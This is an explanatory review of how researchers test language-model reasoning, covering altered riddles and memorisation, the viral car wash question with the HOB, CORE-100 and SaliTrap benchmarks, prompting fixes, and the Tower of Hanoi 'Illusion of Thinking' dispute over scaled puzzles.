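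| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, while people did much better. The models looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. They looked for one in about half of all their answers to these riddles, compared with 11.6% for people.

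The memory test makes recall a much more convincing explanation than the scores alone do. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and 0.76 for the altered riddle. With that increase, a model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle would drop to about 43%. If some riddles were just harder to understand than others, the odds should have moved in the same direction for both versions.

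A model can remember a riddle and still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles from memory as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but solved 86% of the altered ones, slightly more than people did. At least one model therefore reasoned flexibly on most of these riddles, although Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models have not yet achieved flexible reasoning. They also ran the models without extended reasoning, so the other models' low scores may not apply to the way people normally use them for difficult questions.

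The human baseline is also an imperfect comparison because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The remaining people had no old answer to recall, whereas the models had often memorised the riddle. A fairer comparison would give the altered riddles to people who know the originals well. Some of them would probably give the old answer too, especially if they were reading quickly. The existing baseline does show that most people can understand the altered questions as intended. *PHANTOM RECALL* claims that models do much worse than people on its puzzles but gives no human score.

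Another objection is that it is sensible to look for a trick. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, and nearly every such question on the internet has a trick answer. Some of the altered riddles are very strange without one. In one example, a boat is filled with people, there is more than a single person on board, and the solver has to explain how that is possible.

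Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models' guess may be statistically reasonable, but reply that the models are still guessing from the question's form rather than its content. The human results partly support them, since most people who saw the same odd questions gave the plain answer.

### What happens after publication

An altered puzzle is most useful before it becomes well known. Once researchers publish it with the correct answer, later models may train on it, and a correct answer is again weak evidence of reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect this happened with the Alice problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after they first released their problems, scored close to 40% on the cousins question without the usual fluctuations, while most other ordinary models scored below 20%. They can't confirm this without seeing the training data, and the model may simply have been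 better.

The same doubt now applies to Ullman's transparent bag and to the 30 altered riddles, which Fascendini and colleagues published in full with their answers. Wrong answers are still informative, because a model that gives the old answer even after possible exposure to the new one has a persistent problem. Testers need new, private alterations to interpret a correct answer. They can also run Fascendini and colleagues' completion test on the altered riddles to see whether a model has memorized them.

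## The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post spread to the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

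A model could fail the altered riddles by recalling the solution to the well-known original, but the car wash question had no original. The short distance seems to mislead models, because it is normally a good reason to walk. Within months, researchers had turned the joke into a controlled experiment.

### The first large test

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, published Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose "drive" on the first run. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and five chose "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models never did.

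Opper had Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich says this is a better result than 48 of the 53 models achieved. The correct number is 46, because seven models were right at least eight times out of ten.

Both sets of results come from vendors, and Opper's article recommends the company's own product for failures of this kind. The survey also measures quick answers, since people had only two buttons and no reason to think for long. Some people who chose "walk" may have overlooked that the car has to be at the car wash, while others may have assumed that nobody would ask unless it was already there.

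In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay attributes the failures mainly to small models and to models with extended thinking switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, fairly old model, was right every time.

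Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says in the same article that the question no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit. She gives no measurements, but contamination is very likely for a question that spread so widely.

### Why a correct answer is ambiguous

A model can get the right answer without remembering it or thinking about the car. On Opper's first run, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

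Few models give themselves away so clearly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model may also choose "drive" because it treats driving as the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. To find out, the tester can remove the hidden constraint, which here is that the car must be at the destination. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home and walking is the better choice. The two answers together give four possible patterns:

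| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer depends on the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | The model applies the constraint even when it is absent |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the constraint |
| Walk | Drive | The model has the two cases reversed |

Models that follow either of the first two patterns get full marks on a test that only asks about washing the car. Opper's test only asked about that, so it can't show whether Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite took account of the car or just favoured driving.

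### From 10 metres to 100 kilometres

Li and colleagues first varied the distance. They used seven open-weight models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, whose log-probabilities they could read directly. For each of 14 distances *d*, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, they calculated a score:

*s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)*

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as probable, and at 0 the two are equally probable. The control was the same measurement for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive.

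If the constraint settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance, and there would be no reason for it to vary with distance as the coffee score does. If the constraint were only one consideration among others, it would lower the score by some amount *δ* without removing the influence of distance:

*s(d) for the car wash ≈ s(d) for coffee − δ*

The results fit the second equation much better. In all seven models, the two curves had a similar shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1.

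Qwen3-32B's score was +8.4 for coffee 10 metres away, and 5 kilometres was the first tested distance at which it preferred to drive. For the car wash, its score at 10 metres was +4.9, and it switched to driving at 2 kilometres. The need to wash the car therefore affected the answer, but not nearly enough to make the model drive 100 metres. Six of the seven models behaved like this, switching to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The results were similar for two related errands, filling a car with petrol and replacing a flat tyre.

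The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues think it was right for the wrong reason. Its score still fell as the distance grew, and its preference for walking was weak to begin with (+0.9 for coffee 10 metres away), so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. This is plausible, but the falling score is weak evidence on its own. A person who knows that the car must be there might well also be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 100 metres, because the longer trip is also too far to walk comfortably.

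A high correlation also doesn't show that the shift is constant, because correlation ignores how steep each curve is. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9. The six models failed whether or not the shift is constant, because distance strongly influenced an answer that it shouldn't affect at all.

A more serious limit is that Li and colleagues took the scores straight after the word "Final:", before the model had written anything. The results therefore describe an immediate preference, which may differ from the answer a model gives after a chain of thought. The two clearly differed for GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured "drive" in all six wordings of the question about a car wash 100 metres away but chose it only once in ten written replies to Opper's 50-metre version.

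### Other hidden constraints

To see how far the problem extends beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts called HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark. Each of the main scenarios combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint:

- Presence: something has to be at the destination, like the car.
- Capability: the chosen means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
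- Validity: a precondition fails, as when someone plans to drive on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the place doesn't offer the service, like tyre repair at an ordinary petrol station.
- Procedure: a required step or opening time rules the option out.

When a constraint applied, the 14 models tested averaged 84.2% accuracy. Presence constraints were the hardest, at 61.5%, while averages for the other kinds ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. In 19 scenarios that each came in three versions, accuracy fell from 84.3% with a weak cue ("about 2 miles") to 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one ("literally 50 meters").

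HOB also has versions without the constraint, but they differ from the originals in too many ways. The washing prompt mentions a road trip the next day, for example, and the gift card prompt mentions a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs and found only 4 close enough to count as minimal pairs.

### CORE-100

They therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 much more closely matched pairs. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not.

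Human raters decided which scenarios to keep. Five people judged each version separately, and at least four had to prefer the same action. Two more people compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. The benchmark includes 100 of the 141 candidates. Li and colleagues finalized the scenarios before showing them to any model and chose their main analysis in advance.

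They lowered the minimum score for natural wording that a scenario needed to be chosen from 4 to 3 out of 5. With the original minimum, no scenario that met the other criteria would have passed. Some of the texts may therefore sound a little artificial.

The car wash question was apparently excluded. The list of excluded scenarios includes HOB's code for the car wash, with a note that the scenario failed validation after one rewrite. This is consistent with the survey, in which fewer than four in five people chose "drive", though a different part of the scenario may have caused the failure.

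In July 2026, Li and colleagues put the scenarios to ten models. Each model chose between two labelled actions seven times per version, with its reasoning at the default setting. They call the action that the constraint would require, such as driving, the constraint-heavy action. Selectivity is how much more often a model chooses it when the constraint applies than when it doesn't:

*selectivity = P(constraint-heavy action, constraint present) − P(constraint-heavy action, constraint removed)*

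Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint-heavy action every time the constraint applied and 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The human raters' selectivity is 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that never drives.

The table gives the results for six of the ten models. The percentages are how often each chose the constraint-heavy action.

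| | Constraint present (%) | Constraint removed (%) | Selectivity | Rank with constraint present | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
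| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 0.867 | | |

An ordinary test, with only the constrained versions, would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first and DeepSeek R1 fifth. Paired scoring ranks Claude Opus 4.6 fourth and DeepSeek R1 second. The confidence intervals of the top five models overlap, so their exact order is uncertain. GPT-5.4 is clearly below them, though the ordinary test would show only a modest difference between it and DeepSeek R1.

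It is also possible to work out how much the ordinary test flatters a model. Average accuracy over both versions is (1 + selectivity)/2, which is 0.908 for Claude Opus 4.6. The ordinary test gives it 1.00, or 9.2 points more. In general, the difference is half the gap between the two error rates:

*overstatement = ½ × (rate of applying absent constraints − rate of missing real ones)*

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so the ordinary test overstated every model's performance by 4.3 to 11.1 points.

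The two kinds of error aren't equally bad, though. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets it, while someone who walks to the car wash to have the car washed has wasted the trip. Without a constraint, the right answers are everyday preferences, and a user might reasonably favour a model that is too cautious. Selectivity weights both errors equally because it measures whether the answer depends on the constraint, which isn't quite the same as how useful the advice is.

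Li and colleagues calculated the human score of 0.867 from the same ratings they used to choose the scenarios, and they dropped scenarios on which people disagreed. A new group of raters would probably score lower, so the finding that nine of the ten models were less selective than people is less certain than it looks.

### Where the car wash error remains

Presence was again the hardest kind of constraint. The ten models averaged 73% correct in the 16 presence scenarios and at least 92% for each of the other kinds. In one scenario, someone is having new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, and the models recommended driving only 46% of the time.

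Li and colleagues' results on the car wash problem are more mixed than their conclusion that frontier models have not solved it. On the presence scenarios, only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers and 28% of Llama 4 Scout's were right, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. These last four models still applied constraints that weren't there.

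A further comparison tested whether models fail because they overlook the constraint. One version of each scenario stated the missing fact, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Another added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's light gray cover. Llama 4 Scout did 16 points better with the useful fact than with the irrelevant one, and GPT-OSS-120B did 12 points better. Adding the irrelevant clause barely changed any model's score. So these two models could often use the fact when the prompt stated it, but had trouble supplying it themselves.

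Paired tests also need careful marking. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark 480 answers that they already knew to be right or wrong. It made no mistakes when its instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the reply. When the instructions also described the scenario's constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained versions as wrong. A tester who used those instructions would have wrongly concluded that the models almost always applied the constraint when it was absent.

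### Prompts that seem to fix it

Several people looked for an instruction that would make models answer "drive". In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested STAR, a method for answering job interview questions by going through the Situation, Task, Action and Result. Jo ran each set of instructions 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away.

| Instructions | "Drive" out of 20 |
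|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with details about the user and the car | 6 |
| Adviser, with STAR | 17 |
| Adviser, with STAR and the details | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

The details included the car's location, which was the user's driveway. The model still failed 14 times out of 20, so uncertainty about where the car was can't explain most of its errors. STAR helped much more, apparently because it usually led the model to identify the right task. In its written steps, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The last two rows show gains of only two correct answers and then one more, which could easily be chance.

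In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the STAR instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 20 runs, and then in 100 out of 100. Jo also put STAR inside the 60-line prompt of a real interview coaching product. With that prompt, the same model scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through STAR, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. That is good evidence that the order of answering and reasoning can matter, but the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of ways. Removing only the instructions about leading with the answer would be a much better test.

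The perfect score is hard to interpret too, because Jo never asked Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR. The model may have improved enough to answer correctly anyway, or learned the answer from the internet. Neither study included a version in which walking was right, so an instruction that made the model always recommend driving would have produced the same score.

Li and colleagues checked for this by placing three other instructions before the CORE-100 questions. The first told the model to think step by step, the second to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. They didn't test STAR, but the third instruction is fairly close to its Task step. Testing each instruction on four models gave 12 comparisons.

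Only one of the 12 estimates showed a significant improvement in selectivity after correction for multiple tests, and half were negative. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.041, a small gain for a model already near the top.

Listing the necessary conditions helped GPT-5.4 much more on HOB, where it raised the share of prompts the model answered correctly in all ten trials from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, it barely changed accuracy when a constraint applied (up 0.4 points), but the model more often acted as if a constraint applied when it did not (up 4.9 points), so selectivity fell by 0.044. GPT-5.4 had room to improve, since it still missed more than half of the presence constraints.

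The HOB gain may still be real, because GPT-5.4 also improved on HOB's unconstrained versions, which a stronger preference for the cautious option would not explain. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, answer format and marking, and Li and colleagues can't tell which difference matters.

Llama 4 Scout's results show more clearly how overall scores can mislead. The same instruction raised its total on HOB by 6.6 points, but accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the prompts with a constraint, where the instruction was supposed to help. The whole gain came from prompts without a constraint.

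A fourth instruction was the clearest case of a misleading fix. It asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then chose the constraint-heavy action 31 percentage points more often when there was no constraint, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy with a constraint barely changed, so someone testing only questions with a constraint would have missed the harm.

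These results come from four models and one wording of each instruction. They don't settle whether STAR would raise selectivity, but they do show that a higher rate of "drive" answers is not enough to establish that it would.

### SaliTrap and unused knowledge

A model that recommends walking presumably has the information that a car wash requires a car. Jo found some evidence of this by responding to each wrong answer with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected its answer in 19 of 20 cases, but the follow-up question nearly reveals the answer.

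Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale with SaliTrap, a benchmark from July 2026. Each of its 1,145 items is a request that can't succeed, with numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. In one, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of supermarket goods with 28 of their 320 amusement park tokens, and asks how much change to expect after a discount. The supermarket won't accept the tokens, so the calculation is pointless. Others involve carrying sand in an open funnel, or trying to raise an exam score by starting to study after the results are out.

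One of the two options in the car wash question works, but in SaliTrap the model has to reject the request, as in Yang and Wang's tests with overloaded steel beams. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and doesn't go on to provide the plan or calculation.

Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of items, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. The top two models date from April 2026 and are among the newest in these car wash experiments, but both now have successors.

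Wu and colleagues say that each reply belongs to exactly one category, but the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7 imply shares that add up to about 111%. The strict marking also counts some useful replies as failures, such as a warning to the shopper that the tokens probably won't be accepted, followed by the sum in case they are.

These scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them that way. They tried each candidate item on a model from a pool of four, rewrote items that were too easy, and kept those that caused a failure. If a model fails on 1 in 100 ordinary questions, a tester who searches 100,000 of them could collect 1,000 that it fails. The model would score close to zero on that collection, even though it answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly. The four models in the pool were also among the 12 tested,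 so the selection may have lowered their scores more than the others'.

To find out whether models had the knowledge they needed, Wu and colleagues went back to replies in which a model had noticed the problem but completed the task anyway. They retested four models in three ways: hinting that the task might be impossible, stating that it contained a trap, and presenting the impossible claim without the story or the numbers. When given only the claim, the models correctly rejected it in between 90.1% and 96.5% of the new replies. The hint was about as effective for three of the models, but it corrected only 60.1% of the Claude model's replies.

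Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge that the models have. This is very likely true of these replies, but unsurprising, because the model had already mentioned the problem the first time. Replies that never mentioned the problem would be more informative, because the model could have either not known about it or failed to consider it. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about those replies again.

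The tests also had no control with possible claims. Every bare claim was impossible, so a model that tended to reject any claim would have done well, much as a model that always recommends driving does well on the car wash question.

The prompting fixes have the same problem. Telling the models to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%, but it might also have made them reject requests that were possible. Testing them on matching ordinary requests, in which the shopper pays with banknotes and the sand goes in a bucket, would show how much of the improvement is real.

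## Puzzles made larger step by step

Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash, which should not have affected the answer. Other testers make the problem itself larger but keep its rules, so the right answer gets longer while the method of finding it stays the same. A model that knows the method should be able to use it at any size, unless it makes a slip or reaches its length limit. The size at which it starts to fail may therefore be evidence of how it solved the smaller versions.

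The best-known experiment of this kind, from Apple, started a public dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed to almost zero once puzzles reached a certain size. Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the collapse to the experiment's design. Some of Lawsen's objections were right and others needed correcting, and Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response to the critics.

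### Four puzzles at many sizes

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they suspected contamination in maths tests. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, as we would expect if the older problems were in the models' training data. The puzzles also have a size *N* that the tester can raise one step at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
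| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs and a two-person boat |
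| Blocks World | Restack *N* blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move meant failure. The study mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

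On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. This shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the models had not developed problem-solving methods that generalise to larger puzzles, and that there is a basic limit to how well they can use extra computation.

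Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This reading is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm produces each move directly. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping tries one move after another and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model following it still has to search for the solution.

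### Room for the answer

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected first that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi needs:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 330,000 |

Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not solve puzzles with 13 disks or more. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes.

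This can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes only 2,600 tokens. The first wrong move also came early, typically around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten.

The first version of Lawsen's comment made a stronger argument. Lawsen assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. That would put the limit at about seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix and raised the limit to 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also corrected the number of tokens per move from five to ten, and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

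*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the last reply had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They often made legal moves that shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

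This is good evidence that the length of a single reply isn't the only problem. It doesn't show how much length matters, because the researchers compared Gemini with results for Claude and DeepSeek that they read off Shojaee and colleagues' graphs. Running Gemini on the whole puzzle in a single reply would have been a better control.

### Puzzles that have no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and these have no solution. If a boat holds two or three people, the largest number of pairs that can cross is:

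*N = 2k − 1*

Here *k* is the number of people the boat holds, so the limit is three pairs for a two-person boat and five for a three-person boat. If the boat holds four, any number of pairs can cross.

The scoring counted every attempt at an impossible puzzle as a failure. Lawsen adds that models lost marks for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution, but gives no example of a model doing so. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs, though they mildly describe the problem as a shift in the puzzle's "dynamics". They reply that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Errors came as early as the fourth move. The objection therefore invalidates the results for the larger sizes but doesn't explain the collapse.

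When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, because one actor and their agent can stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time. No actor is separated from their agent, and the solution takes 197 crossings in a repeating pattern. This method doesn't work with a three-person boat because two pairs don't fit.

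Gemini's success shows that it could keep up a simple routine for about 200 moves. This success is much weaker evidence that the model can solve hard River Crossing puzzles, since the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

### Lists that stop early

Lawsen also quotes a model that broke off its list of moves with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The simulator would mark this as a failure even if the model could have finished.

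In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often reasoning models give up because the answer would be too long. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and had another model look for remarks to that effect. They attributed 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to giving up in this way. The share was 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

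These shares are rough. On a sample of 50 replies, the automatic judge flagged 21% of those that people had cleared and missed 20% of those that people had flagged. It also looked for remarks about length, which a model can make while still trying to write the answer.

Some of the remarks may have been correct. Igbinedion and colleagues say that every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but they also estimate that Claude needs about 25 tokens per move, because their format spelled out each move in words. At that rate, 12 disks need about 102,000 tokens, more than the Claude models' limit of 64,000.

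A training experiment better tests whether giving up causes the failures. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions without remarks about length. On puzzles with seven disks, a size left out of the training, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more puzzle out of 30. This model evidently couldn't solve most of the puzzles even when it didn't remark on their length.

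### Small errors over many moves

A long list can also go wrong because of occasional slips. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

*P(whole list correct) = p^(2^N − 1)*

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which squares the chance of success. If a model solves 83% of puzzles with seven disks, it makes about one error in 680 moves. At that rate, it would solve 69% with eight disks, 22% with ten and almost none with 12. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the error rate per move hasn't changed.

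The table compares this prediction with Igbinedion and colleagues' results. Each prediction uses only the model's score at seven disks.

| Disks | o4-mini (%) | Predicted | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Predicted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83 | | 82 | | 74 | |
| 8 | 61 | 69 | 55 | 67 | 41 | 55 |
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 |

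The prediction is somewhat too high at eight disks but close at ten. The data are not entirely reliable, because each size reportedly had 30 puzzles, and one attempt at each can't produce a score of 2%. Even so, a fixed rate of slips is enough to produce a curve of roughly this shape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve has much the same shape as the others, although the judge attributed most of its failures to giving up. An accuracy curve therefore can't show which of the two explanations is right.

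Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, kept the number of disks at ten and varied the number of moves by asking for only the first *c*. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be wrong, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as *c* grew.

Raju and Netrapalli explain this by small errors in attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens. In their theory, the errors build up over a long text until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. This gives the accuracy *a* as:

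*a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)*

Here *r* is the amount of noise per token, *q* is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to:

*a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))*

With *r* = 0.0001, the formula predicts 98% accuracy for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. If slips were independent and accuracy at 100 moves were also 63%, it would be 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The formula predicts that accuracy stays near perfect for longer and then falls more steeply, which matched the results better.

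Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse comes from accumulated random errors, not a failure of reasoning. The experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when a model has no planning to do. The evidence about attention is weaker, because other internal causes could produce a similar curve. The two sides also use the word "reasoning" differently, since Shojaee and colleagues count the inability to apply a known rule hundreds of times as a limit on reasoning.

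Two of Shojaee and colleagues' results are harder to explain by solution length. One is the early failure in River Crossing. The other is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got through more than 100 moves with ten. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for ten, so the model failed on moves it could get right in the smaller puzzle. First errors vary a lot by chance, and 25 attempts is a small sample. But if the difference is real, the larger puzzle made the model less reliable from the start, perhaps because the model put less effort into it.

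Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 to see whether random sampling caused the collapse. It then failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of puzzles with normal sampling. This makes sampling an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

### Newer models, with and without tools

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The newest models were GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which all now have successors. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth level of difficulty in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding at higher difficulty than the other models. Only GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained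 stable in River Crossing.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But the formula for independent slips, which they also use, predicts a sharp collapse even for a model that follows the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake. Their scoring labels a reply a "collapse" if the model doesn't finish within its token budget, so Lawsen's objection about length applies here too. Their checking program for Checker Jumping also accepts jumps over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

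Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show more clearly where newer models go wrong. They gave the model a winning strategy, barred tools and asked for one move at a time, showing it only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most errors of this kind. Pushkin and Abbé report that Meyerson and colleagues used a similar method to complete a million-step version without a mistake.

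Voting worked less well for Checker Jumping because the errors were concentrated in a few positions. In these positions, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 could be wrong more than half the time, so the most common answer was wrong too. o4-mini mostly chose the right move but miscopied the board afterwards. It tended to lose a red checker from a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Numbering the checkers, as Pushkin and Abbé suggest, would test whether much of the collapse is due to the notation.

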